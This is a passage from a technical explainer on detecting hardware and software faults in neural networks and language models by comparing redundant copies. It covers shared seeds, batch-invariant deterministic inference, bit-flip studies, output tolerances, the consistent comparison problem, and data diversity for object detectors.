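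Kim's result gives a simpler lower limit on the number of outputs, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ). The divergence is 0.092 for one output, and each further independent output adds the same amount. For 1% false alarms and 90% detection, the total has to reach 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) = 3.82, so any test needs at least 42 outputs. Karvonen and colleagues likewise report that single tokens of a language model typically carry too little signal for a reliable decision, and they combine scores from many tokens in all their experiments.

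When faults are rare, an alarm after 266 comparisons is still probably false. It multiplies the odds of a fault by 90 (0.9/0.01), which raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to only 0.9%. If the engineer accepts only one false alarm in 100,000 tests, the formula gives about 630 comparisons, and an alarm then raises the same initial probability to 90%.

These figures apply when the comparisons are independent, the engineer knows the healthy rate and the fault affects every output. If the fault affected one output in ten, the disagreement rate would rise only from 46% to 47.1%, and the original test would need about 27,000 comparisons.

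Repeating the comparison does not help detect a transient fault, which might spoil only one of the 266 outputs. One spoiled output adds 0.11 to the expected number of mismatches, while variation between healthy copies gives that number a standard deviation of about 8. Even when a fault persists, the system may act on hundreds of the faulty copy's outputs before the test detects it.

### What shared random numbers change

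Healthy copies with a shared seed and identical logits never disagree, though each still samples its actions from P. A faulty copy must sometimes disagree with a healthy one, because the two can't agree on an action more often than either of them chooses it. For the first faulty copy, the limits are 50% for looking up the order, 20% for escalation and 10% for clarification. The two therefore agree at most 80% of the time and disagree at least 20% of the time, which is the total variation distance between their distributions.

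The actual rate depends on how the copies turn random numbers into actions. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive it for the Gumbel-max trick. Two copies with a shared seed agree with probability

Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ),

where the outer sum covers the answers that both copies can give. For the first faulty copy, the three terms are 1/2, 1/5.17 and 1/10. They add up to 79.4%, so the copies disagree 20.6% of the time. Daliri and colleagues also prove that with this method the disagreement rate never exceeds 2D/(1 + D), where D is the total variation distance. For D = 0.2 this is 33%.

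When a small model is used to guess the tokens of a larger one, agreement should be as high as possible. In fault detection, agreement between a healthy and a faulty copy is a missed fault, so a method that produces less agreement can be better. One example is the method that lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and uses a single random number. With this method, the first faulty copy disagrees with the healthy one whenever the number falls between 0.5 and 0.7 or between 0.8 and 0.9, which is 30% of the time.

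The table compares independent draws with a shared seed for each of the faults above.

| Copy compared with a healthy one | Look up, escalate, clarify | Total variation distance | Disagreement, independent draws | Disagreement, shared seed and Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 70%, 20%, 10% | 0 | 46% | 0% |
| Temperature too high | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.2 | 57% | 20.6% |
| Temperature zero | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |
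| Never escalates | 73.3%, 0%, 26.7% | 0.2 | 46% | 29.4% |
| Never looks up the order | 0%, 66.7%, 33.3% | 0.7 | 83% | 70% |

With a shared seed, every fault in the table raises the disagreement rate, including the two that independent draws would hide or misrepresent. A single mismatch also proves that there is a fault, however rare faults are. If the first fault in the table persists, ten comparisons with fresh random numbers have a 90% chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. Independent draws need 266 comparisons for the same chance, with a 1% false alarm rate. A transient fault that changed the probabilities in the same way for only one output would have a 20.6% chance of being caught.

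A copy with the wrong seed is an exception to the link between disagreement and total variation. It draws from P like a healthy copy, and its answers are just as good, but it disagrees with the others 46% of the time. The comparator correctly reports this as a configuration fault.

Rounding can make healthy copies disagree, so a single mismatch does not prove a fault. Suppose healthy copies of the support system disagreed 2% of the time, roughly the most that Karvonen and colleagues observed for tokens, and the first faulty copy disagreed 20.6% of the time. One mismatch would then raise the probability of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to about 10 in 10,000. For one mismatch to make a fault more likely than not, engineers would have to reduce healthy disagreement to about 1 in 48,000, which requires special measures to make the arithmetic repeatable.

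### Faulty outputs that a healthy copy could have produced

Suppose the first faulty copy escalates the case. It does so 30% of the time, and a healthy copy produces the same output 20% of the time, so the escalation raises the probability of a fault from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. A more sophisticated comparator could not extract more from it, because the ratio of 30% to 20% is all the evidence the output contains.

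An output proves a fault by itself only if a healthy copy could never have produced it. The softmax function gives every token some probability above zero, so a language model that samples from its full vocabulary could in principle produce any output. Many engines first discard all but the most likely tokens, so a discarded token in the output points to a fault unless rounding moved a borderline token across the cutoff. Karvonen and colleagues score such a token as an infinite deviation, but in practice they cap the score at a fixed maximum so that a few rare cases do not dominate the result.

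Any other evidence has to come from outside the output. If the comparator has the random numbers that the copy should have used, it can calculate that a healthy copy would have looked up the order this time, so the escalation exposes the fault. Without those numbers, an operator can still ask whether escalating was right, but a wrong escalation does not prove a fault, because a healthy copy would make the same mistake one time in five.

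## Removing the randomness and comparing outputs exactly

If healthy copies always produce identical outputs, an ordinary comparator works again because any mismatch proves a fault. Image classifiers on matching hardware may already meet this condition. Language models meet it only if engineers control everything that can change the output.

### What the copies must share

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call an inference system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state always produce bit-identical logits at every output position both requests reach, whatever else the system is doing. The definition applies to a fixed configuration, which includes the weights, the number formats and any hardware or software details that affect the values. It allows sampling because it treats the state of the random number generator as part of the input.

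Duplicated copies therefore need the same weights, software versions, type of chip and input. If the network uses a clock, a database or a web page, the system has to fetch the value once, pass it to every copy and log it so that engineers can repeat the run. At temperatures above zero, the copies also need a shared seed and a sampling routine that depends on nothing else. According to LMSYS, the standard routine in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, is not repeatable under batching. SGLang's deterministic mode replaces it with one that computes Gumbel noise from a hash of the seed.

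Rounding differences remain. Thinking Machines points out that a server that receives the same set of requests gives the same outputs. Two copies that processed identical batches in the same order would therefore agree without special kernels, much as the railway computers agree because they receive the same messages in the same order. This is practical for a dedicated controller but difficult on a busy public service, where the batches depend on when requests arrive and finish. The operator could process every request alone, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-42* that this severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle. The other option is to make the arithmetic independent of the batch.

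### Fixing the order of addition

Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention are the three operations in a typical language model that add up long lists of numbers. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels for all three to make them batch-invariant, which means they add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. In the simplest kernel, one processing core computes the whole sum for each token. In a larger batch, each core handles several tokens in turn, which doesn't change any of the sums. In a small batch, the batch-invariant kernel leaves some cores idle instead of splitting the sums among them. The lost speed matters little, because small batches run quickly anyway.

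In matrix multiplication, the kernel divides the result into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to a core. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a large GPU, so a fast kernel may split the sums within each tile. It may also switch to a different hardware instruction for small batches, and each instruction can add numbers in its own internal order. Thinking Machines keeps both choices constant by compiling one configuration and using it for every batch size. Its kernel was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. The loss was much larger in a test reported in *LLM-42*, where the standard library reached 527 trillion operations per second and the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion, 63% less.

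Attention is the hardest of the three because it combines information from all earlier tokens, and the order in which it adds them can depend on how the engine has divided the text as well as on the batch. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles cached tokens separately from new ones. It needs three blocks for 80 cached tokens and two for 48 new ones. If all 128 tokens are new, it needs only four blocks, so it adds the same numbers in different groups. Thinking Machines avoids this by writing the new tokens into the cache before the sum begins.

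Attention kernels also have to split long sums, because an engine that generates one token at a time has little else to divide among the cores. The number of parts usually depends on the load, so 1,000 tokens might be split into four parts of 250 or two parts of 500. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens are always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

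The rest of the engine has to preserve these boundaries. LMSYS gives the example of two 6,000-token prompts on a server that processes at most 8,192 tokens at once. The usual scheduler would fill the space left after the first prompt with 2,192 tokens of the second, so where it cuts the second prompt depends on the length of the first. SGLang's deterministic mode cuts prompts only at multiples of the fixed part size, which is 2,048 tokens in the example.

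Batch-invariant kernels are not enough if the engine chooses among several of them. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that engines pick kernels by batch size, and two kernels that compute the same sum can round it differently. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used engine, keep only one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues instead keep the fast kernels and fix the few values that determine the choice. For one attention kernel, fixing three values was enough. They also replaced the routine that adds partial results from several chips with one that always adds them in the same order.

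### What repeatability costs

With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical, whereas before there had been 80 different ones. Thinking Machines measured the slowdown on a smaller model that answered 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each. The kernels increased the time from 26 seconds to 55, and a better attention kernel reduced it to 42.

Researchers have since tried to avoid the slow kernels by controlling the shape of the batch. A kernel should add numbers in the same order if its batches always have the same dimensions, so the engine can keep its fast kernels and pad smaller batches to a fixed size. This works only if a request's position within the batch doesn't affect its output. *CoRun* (2026) reports 15% to 324% more throughput with this method than with batch-invariant inference. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a similar method, tested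 with batches of four.

| Method | Measured by | Cost compared with the ordinary engine |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM, 2025 | Thinking Machines | 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2025, one chip | LMSYS | 34% more time on average |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, 2026, four chips | Xin and colleagues | 1.59 to 6.34 times the latency per token |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode, 2026, four chips | Xin and colleagues | 2.83 to 10.3 times the latency per token |
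| Fast kernels with a fixed choice, four chips | Xin and colleagues | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token |
| Fixed batch shape | *BlockLock* | 5.4% to 6.9% more latency |

The methods' developers reported the low figures themselves, from workloads they chose. Xin and colleagues also tuned their system to each workload, and found that it could take about four times as long with settings tuned for the wrong kind of traffic.

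These slowdowns add to the overhead of duplication. If chip time rises in proportion to the slowdown, two copies that each take 34% longer use about 2.7 times the chip time of one ordinary copy. With a slowdown of 4% to 17%, they use 2.1 to 2.3 times as much.

### Where copies still disagree

An inference engine's deterministic mode does not guarantee identical logits. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang on one type of chip, varying the batch, how the engine divided the prompt, and the contents of the cache. They also compared logits from generating a text token by token with logits from processing the same text as a prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed all 784 comparisons. SGLang's mode also passed them all with one attention kernel, but with another, the logits matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between generation and prompt processing. On Gemma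 3 4B, both engines' modes produced mismatches in every type of comparison. In one configuration of vLLM, changing the batch alone altered the logits in 103 of 296 comparisons.

A copy that restarts in the middle of an answer has lost its cache, so it has to process the text written so far as a prompt, whereas the other copies generated that text. Its logits may therefore differ slightly from theirs, even though all the copies are healthy. Qin and colleagues caution that such mismatches are not necessarily bugs. Most would not change the chosen token, so comparing only the tokens would raise fewer false alarms than comparing the logits.

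Batch-invariant kernels do not remove output differences caused by different chip types or software versions. An operator who replaces one copy's GPU with a newer model, or updates the driver on one machine before the other, can expect mismatches between healthy copies. Customers of a commercial service cannot control the hardware or software. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues point out in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that a provider may also replace the model without changing its name. OpenAI returns a code that identifies the system configuration, which helps customers notice a change but not prevent it.

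Even a successful test may be too small to detect rare disagreements. If healthy copies disagreed 0.3% of the time, 1,000 independent runs would all match about 5% of the time. If one pair in 10,000 were faulty, that 0.3% disagreement rate would produce about 30 false alarms for every faulty pair. The Thinking Machines test also used only one prompt. Qin and colleagues therefore built an engine, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to verify that batching, caching and scheduling cannot change its logits. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof assumes that the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU code is correct. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

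### Masked faults, crashes and silent corruption

Researchers study the effects of hardware faults by fault injection, or deliberately flipping bits while a program runs. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters on an Nvidia A100 chip and flipped random bits in the registers that individual GPU instructions were using. They ran each model 4,000 times, with one to eight flips per run.

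With one flip, 78.3% of runs on average produced exactly the fault-free output, and the other 21.7% crashed or gave a different output. With eight flips, the share that crashed or gave a different output rose to 85.6%. Eight independent faults, each with a 21.7% chance of causing either result, would give almost the same figure, 1 − 0.783⁸ = 85.9%, so there is little sign that the faults made each other worse.

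Crashes came mainly from corrupted memory addresses, and their share grew as the number of flips rose. For most bit positions, crashes were much more common than silent corruption. Flips in the low-order bits crashed about 17% of runs and silently corrupted fewer than 1%. An operator can notice a crash without a comparator, but a second copy is still useful because it can deliver the output.

Chai and colleagues count a run as silent corruption if any token differs from the fault-free output. An exact comparator applies the same test, so with a fault-free, repeatable second copy it would have detected all of these cases. Most of the corruptions resulted from wrong numbers and the rest from wrong addresses. Flips in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number were the worst, silently corrupting up to 24% of runs. One such flip turned 0.2 into about 7 × 10³⁷.

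A comparator that checks only tokens misses every masked fault. This is harmless if the fault is transient, but a damaged chip may produce the right tokens for one prompt and the wrong ones for the next. If healthy copies produce identical logits, the operator can compare the logits too and catch some faults before they change a token.

### How much harm the faults do

A changed token does not always make an answer wrong. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured accuracy instead. They tested three models of roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tasks. In each run they flipped one bit, either in an intermediate result or in a stored weight, and they repeated this ten times for each question. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and up to 5.01 points on mathematics and programming.

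A fault's effect depended on where and when it occurred. On multiple-choice questions, the first token usually contains the answer, so later faults changed little. A wrong intermediate result affects one calculation, although the error can spread through the cache and the generated text. A flipped weight is reused for every later token. If it stays flipped until somebody reloads the weights, it is a persistent fault, and a copy that retries may repeat the mistake.

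Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, examined what the corrupted answers look like. They flipped each weight bit with a probability between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴, in models that solved competition mathematics or wrote programs. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, the lowest probability flips an average of 0.1 bits and the highest flips 11 million.

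At low bit-flip rates, the wrong answers were mostly fluent text with faulty reasoning. At higher rates, the mathematics models began to mix languages or stop early, and eventually produced meaningless tokens. The programming models changed more abruptly. Above a rate of 10⁻⁹, which is about 110 flipped bits in a 7-billion-parameter model, all their corrupted outputs were meaningless. At the lowest rate, most runs would contain no flipped bits, so flipped bits probably didn't cause some of the faulty reasoning there.

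Without a second copy, meaningless tokens are easy to detect, but fluent, wrong reasoning is hard to distinguish from a mistake the model could have made without a fault. An exact comparator does not have to judge the reasoning, because it reports a fault whenever the answer differs from that of a copy with intact weights.

### Comparing only part of the computation

Running a full second copy takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues repeated only the most vulnerable step. Their system generates the first token, generates it again from the same cache and compares the two. If they differ, it discards the answer and starts again. This detected 82.2% of the injected computation faults that reduced accuracy and added only 3.37% to the time before the first token appeared. Most misses occurred when the fault had corrupted the cache, because both calculations then read the same wrong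 values and produced the same wrong token. The method also cannot detect faults that occur after the first token.

A similar problem arises in training, where several copies of a model work on different data and combine their results at every step. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, cite Google's report that silent data corruption disrupted the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day run. Error-correcting memory does not prevent all such incidents, because it protects stored data but not calculations.

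One proposed defence is to make training deterministic and compare checksums of the weights across the copies. This can catch a change confined to one copy's weights. But if a fault corrupts one copy's calculation before the copies combine their results, every copy receives the same corrupted update and the checksums still match. To detect such a fault by comparison, two machines would have to do the same calculation and check their results against each other before combining them with the others'.

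### Agreement on wrong answers

Repeatable copies reproduce every shared fault exactly, so their agreement is no evidence that the answer is right. Qin and colleagues state that their definition does not require correctness, so a deterministic system can consistently produce the wrong logits.

For many tasks, errors learned in training are a larger problem than hardware faults. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered 85.2% of the questions in a science test without faults. Two fault-free, repeatable copies would agree on every question and be wrong on 14.8% of them. A single computation fault in every run, at the most damaging stage, lowered accuracy to 81.8%. Even then, detecting and correcting every fault would recover only 3.4 percentage points. The gain is far smaller in normal operation, where faults are rare.

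The conditions that make outputs repeatable also give the copies more faults in common. Copies that run the same software on the same type of chip share any compiler bug or flaw in the chip's design. If every copy had the bug that stopped Anthropic's system from choosing the most likely tokens, the comparator would find no difference. Running the copies on different chips or with different software could expose such a fault, but then healthy copies would no longer match exactly.

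A shared seed makes faults easier to detect, but it also prevents voting from correcting an unlucky draw, because every copy makes the same draw. At temperature 1, the customer-support system with four possible actions denies a request 1.9% of the time. With a shared seed, all three copies deny it in those cases, and the voter outputs the denial. If the copies drew independently, at least two would deny the same request only about 0.1% of the time.

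### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues reject deterministic inference as a default goal. They argue that a language model represents a probability distribution over many possible texts, and producing one fixed answer per prompt hides this distribution. They report that testing models this way made them look reliable even though they often failed when prompts were reworded. Some abilities that emerged in larger models were visible with repeated sampling but not with greedy decoding. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning lost accuracy when every line was the same. Rare dangerous answers appeared only when the researchers sampled many times and varied the prompts.

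These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but they are weaker objections to repeatable arithmetic. An engineer can run a prompt with 1,000 different seeds to study the range of answers and still reproduce any one of them exactly. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty rather than numerical noise, and batch-invariant kernels remove only the noise. In the Feynman test, the proportion of runs that gave "New York City" depended on how the server had batched the requests, so it did not measure the probability the model assigned to those words.

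Their objection does apply to how a comparator uses shared seeds. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. Two copies that draw independently disagree on 48% of attempts, which would warn an operator that the model is unsure. With a shared seed they always agree, so the operator gets no warning. To get the warning as well as the fault check, the operator has to run the question again with other seeds, and each extra run takes about as much computation as another copy.

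## Comparing outputs within a tolerance or by meaning

If engineers cannot make healthy copies produce identical outputs, they can set the comparator to accept small differences and raise an alarm only at large ones. The size of a difference is easy to measure when the output is a distance in metres, but when it is a list of detected objects or a paragraph of text, the comparator has to determine whether two outputs mean the same thing.

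### Setting a tolerance for numbers

A tolerance is the largest difference between outputs that a comparator accepts. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a chapter of *Software Fault Tolerance Techniques and Implementation*, calls outputs within the tolerance "similar results". It points out that a voter treats similar results as correct even when they are all wrong.

Suppose two copies of a network estimate the distance to an obstacle, and each healthy estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The variances add, so the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √2 s. If the tolerance is three times that, or about 4.24s, a healthy pair sets off an alarm 0.27% of the time.

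If a fault adds 2s to every estimate from one copy, the difference centres on 2s, which is 1.41 times its standard deviation. It has to be another 1.59 standard deviations higher to exceed the tolerance, which happens only 5.6% of the time. The table gives the results for other tolerances and for a larger fault.

| Tolerance | False alarm | Detects a shift of 2s | Detects a shift of 6s |
|---|---|---|---|
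| 1.41s | 31.7% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 2.83s | 4.6% | 28% | 98.8% |
| 4.24s | 0.27% | 5.6% | 89% |
| 5.66s | 0.006% | 0.5% | 60% |

The total variation bound applies whatever tolerance is chosen. Some of the difficulty comes from the second copy's noise. An engineer who knew the correct distance could use a tolerance of 3s, which would give the same 0.27% false alarm rate and catch the smaller fault 16% of the time.

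A wider tolerance makes an alarm stronger evidence of a fault. If one pair in 10,000 has a copy with the 6s fault, an alarm raises the probability of a fault to about 3% at a tolerance of 4.24s and to 48% at 5.66s. The 48% figure depends heavily on the noise being normal, because even a few unusually large differences between healthy copies would produce many more false alarms than the formula predicts.

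Missing a small shift may do no harm. If s is 10 centimetres, the 4.24s tolerance is 42 centimetres, and a braking system that can cope with an error of half a metre can also cope with a 20-centimetre shift that the comparator misses. If s is 2 metres, the tolerance is 8.5 metres, and the comparator would accept errors large enough to cause a collision. A usable tolerance has to be larger than healthy variation and smaller than the largest error the application can handle, and for some networks no such value exists. Tolerances work best against faults with enormous effects, such as the flipped exponent bit that turned 0.2 into about 7 × 10³⁷.

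With three copies, a system can mask a fault without setting a tolerance by passing on the middle estimate. If one copy is faulty, the middle estimate stays within the range of the two healthy ones, however large the error. Averaging the three would pass on a third of the error. The middle estimate does not indicate whether a copy is faulty, so the system still needs a tolerance to decide when to call for a repair.

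### The consistent comparison problem

A tolerance is less useful once a program has turned a number into a decision. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that correct programs can produce completely different outputs because tiny differences in their arithmetic put their values on opposite sides of a threshold.

Suppose a car brakes when an obstacle is less than 30 metres away. One copy of its neural network estimates the distance as 29.9 metres and the other as 30.1. The estimates agree well within any sensible tolerance, but only the first would make the car brake.

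Rounding to the nearest metre only moves the boundary at which the copies disagree. Estimates of 29.9 and 30.1 both become 30, so neither copy brakes. But estimates of 29.4 and 29.6, which would both have led to braking before, become 29 and 30, so the copies now disagree. Adding a tolerance of half a metre to the threshold has a similar effect. Both copies brake at 29.9 and 30.1, but they disagree at 30.4 and 30.6. If obstacles are equally likely at any distance up to 100 metres, copies whose estimates are 20 centimetres apart disagree about 0.2% of the time, wherever the boundary is.

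Brilliant and colleagues proved that no form of rounding can solve the problem. Any rule that each copy applies by itself, and that always gives nearby numbers the same result, must give every number the same result. A car with such a rule would either always brake or never brake. This is because the rule has to treat 29.9 and 30.0 alike, then 30.0 and 30.1, and so on in small steps across the whole range.

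With three copies and one threshold, at least two copies end up on the same side, so the voter has a majority, but a second threshold can leave the voter without one. Suppose the car brakes hard if it is closing on the obstacle at more than 10 metres per second and gently if it is slower. One copy computes a distance of 30.1 metres and drives on. The other two compute 29.9 metres, but their closing speeds are 10.01 and 9.99 metres per second, so one brakes hard and the other gently. All three copies are healthy, yet no two agree. A single copy would have acted, so the redundancy itself causes the failure. According to *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, the problem has appeared in several experiments with separately written programs, and there is no general way to estimate how often it will occur.

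The same chapter describes a partial remedy from Brilliant and colleagues. Each program warns the voter when a value comes close to a threshold, and the voter then ignores that program's output. This prevents some false alarms but leaves fewer outputs to vote on. If all the healthy copies are near the threshold, the voter ignores all their outputs, and the system has no fault tolerance at that moment.

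How long a disagreement lasts depends on what the program stores from earlier decisions. A car that makes a new decision from each picture will soon be clearly inside the threshold, and the copies of its program will agree again. An aircraft program that sets its flight mode by height will also recover as the height changes. But if one program permanently excludes a sensor it has classified as broken, and another keeps using it, the two may never agree again. The textbook's only practical advice for such systems is to switch to a backup or a safe state. A language model is closer to the sensor example, because every token it has written remains part of its input.

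The proof assumes that the copies do not communicate. If they exchange their distance estimates and all apply the threshold to the middle estimate, they reach the same decision. The textbook describes this as impractical for separately written programs. Exchanging estimates is easier for copies of one network because they compute the same quantities in the same order. A comparator can collect their raw estimates, check them against a tolerance and apply the threshold once, but the copies then give no protection against a fault in that last step. Copies of a language model would need such an exchange at every token, and each would have to wait for the slowest.

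### Matching detected objects

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "person", and a confidence score. Healthy copies may list the same objects in a different order and place the boxes a few pixels apart, so a comparator must first match the boxes that mark the same object. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

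For example, one copy draws a box 60 pixels wide and 150 high around a pedestrian, and another draws the same box 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 50 × 150 = 7,500 pixels and together cover 70 × 150 = 10,500, so their overlap, the shared area divided by the total, is 0.71. A comparator that requires an overlap of at least 0.5 accepts a sideways shift of up to a third of the box's width. That is 20 pixels for this pedestrian but only 4 for a distant one 12 pixels wide, so small objects cause more false alarms.

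The comparator pairs boxes of the same class that overlap enough, using each box only once. With three copies, it can keep every object that at least two copies detect and average the positions of the matching boxes. *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity* (2023) combines different detectors in a similar way, merging their boxes with a weighted algorithm and choosing the class by consensus voting.

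Each of these steps contains a threshold, and the outputs of healthy copies can fall on opposite sides of it. For example, a pedestrian detected with confidence close to the reporting threshold may appear in only one copy's list. Matching the boxes before applying the confidence threshold avoids this false alarm. Detectors also discard a box as a duplicate if its overlap with a more confident one exceeds a limit. If that limit is 0.5 and the boxes of two people standing close together overlap by 0.49 in one copy and 0.51 in the other, the first copy reports two people and the second reports one.

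Small rates of disagreement add up over a picture. If copies agree on each object 99% of the time, independently, they disagree somewhere in 9.6% of pictures with ten objects. An engineer may therefore design the system to raise an alarm only when the copies disagree about an object that matters, such as one in the car's path.

Hardware faults can have much larger effects than this. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) found in *Hardware faults that matter* that one bit stuck permanently at 1 could produce ghost objects in a whole sequence of pictures, covering up to about 83% of the image. A comparator would easily detect such a ghost if the other copy ran on a healthy chip, but if both copies used the damaged chip and received the same picture, both could output the same ghost.

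### Altering the input on purpose

Conventional duplication gives every copy the same input. In *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), Caro, Brando and Abella of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center proposed giving each copy a slightly different input. The differences change the network's calculations but should not change what it detects, so the comparator checks whether the outputs have the same meaning, not whether their bits match. The researchers intend the method to protect against random hardware faults and the network's own inaccuracies, which copies given the same input share.

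The software *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024) applies the scheme to YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. (DMR and TMR stand for dual and triple modular redundancy, meaning two and three copies.) It can alter the input picture in 17 ways, such as mirroring it, shifting it by 5 pixels, rotating it slightly, blurring it, sharpening it, adding noise or dropping 5% of its pixels. After running the network, the program reverses any mirroring or shift so that the bounding boxes line up. It then merges the results by voting, averaging or taking the maximum, with a default confidence threshold of 0.5.

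The merging rule determines which faults the system masks. Suppose healthy copies give a real pedestrian a confidence of 0.9 and a faulty copy gives 0. With three copies, voting, an average of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.9 all keep the pedestrian. With two copies, the average falls to 0.45 and the system loses the pedestrian, so only the maximum works. But if the faulty copy gives a confidence of 0.9 to a pedestrian who isn't there and the others give 0, the maximum keeps the nonexistent pedestrian. The documented examples for two and three copies all use the maximum, which suits a car that must not overlook anyone, provided it can brake safely for a false detection. Merging also doesn't report disagreements between copies, so detecting the fault requires a separate check.

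The researchers tested the scheme on street scenes from the driving dataset KITTI and on pictures of people and vehicles from the general dataset COCO. They treated cars, buses, motorbikes and trucks as one class, "vehicle". This is a simple form of comparison by meaning, because if one copy reports a bus and another a truck, they still agree that something large is on the road. Broader classes cause fewer false alarms but hide more errors. A system that only has to avoid obstacles can ignore the difference between a bus and a truck, but one that estimates braking distances may have to distinguish them.

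To test the effect of hardware faults, the program picks a random layer of the network and corrupts one random result in it, either in a single copy or in the same operation of every copy. The software runs all copies on one GPU, so a damaged circuit could affect all of them. If the fault always corrupts the left side of the output and one copy processes a mirrored picture, that copy's error appears on the right after the program reverses the mirroring. An unmirrored copy's error stays on the left, so the two errors don't match even though the copies have the same fault.

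The software measures accuracy by mean average precision, a standard score for detectors. Qutub and colleagues criticise such scores as a measure of vulnerability to faults because they describe individual objects rather than whole images. They prefer to count the images in which a fault adds or removes an object, and to weight the errors by severity. This measure is more relevant for a car, because one false object in an otherwise correct image can be enough to make it brake.

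The Barcelona group returned to the scheme in *Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Function Efficiency* (2025). CORDIS, the European Union's research database, lists another 2025 paper by the group under *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*. That paper uses image transformations to defend against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to mislead the network.

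Copies of a detector that run identical software on matching chips may agree to the last bit, in which case an exact comparator catches every fault that changes the output. Altering the input pictures makes the outputs of healthy copies vary, so comparison is no longer certain to catch every such fault, but the system gains some protection against faults the copies share. Whether altering the pictures is worthwhile depends on how often a small alteration corrects an error.

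### Where data diversity comes from

The idea is much older than modern neural networks. Paul Ammann and John Knight called it data diversity in an appendix to Knight's *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (1987), a report to NASA. They noticed that programs often pass extensive tests and then fail on an obscure combination of values. If the inputs that cause a failure form a small region, changing the input slightly may move it out of that region and avoid the failure.

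Ammann and Knight tried this on seven known faults in programs that students had written for an earlier experiment. The programs processed radar points with coordinates between −40 and 40. When a program failed, they moved every point a small distance in a random direction and ran the program again. They assumed that the system could always detect a wrong output. The table shows the share of failures that remained.

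| Fault | One retry, points moved by 0.001 | One retry, points moved by 0.1 | Three retries, points moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 100% | 87% | 75% |
| 7.1 | 92% | 26% | 3% |
| 9.1 | 99% | 39% | 7% |
| The other four | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Larger movements worked better, but an application can accept only movements that don't change the input's meaning. Four faults disappeared after the smallest movement, while fault 6.2 persisted through most attempts.

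Repeated attempts tend to fail together. When retries moved the input by 0.01, 59% of the failures from fault 7.1 remained after one retry. If further retries had been independent, 35% would have remained after two and 21% after three. The measured figures were 43% and 29%, because an input deep inside a failure region is likely to stay there each time it is moved.

Altering the inputs helps a voting system less than it helps one that retries with a perfect check, because the voting system isn't told which output is wrong. Suppose that three copies vote, one with the original input and two with altered ones, and that the original input triggers fault 7.1. The correct output wins only if both altered inputs avoid the fault. From the figures for one and two retries with movements of 0.1, this happens 1 − 2 × 0.26 + 0.11 = 59% of the time. Two retries with a perfect check would correct 89% of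 the failures. Ammann and Knight did not test voting, and they warned that copies with different inputs could land on opposite sides of an output boundary or follow different paths through the program. This is the consistent comparison problem, and moving the inputs on purpose makes it worse.

Some of a neural network's errors may also be confined to small regions of its input space. A detector that misses a pedestrian because of an unlucky pattern of pixels may find the same person in a mirrored picture. But if the detector never learned to recognise people in wheelchairs, every copy will probably miss them, even when some copies receive mirrored pictures, and the comparator will report agreement.

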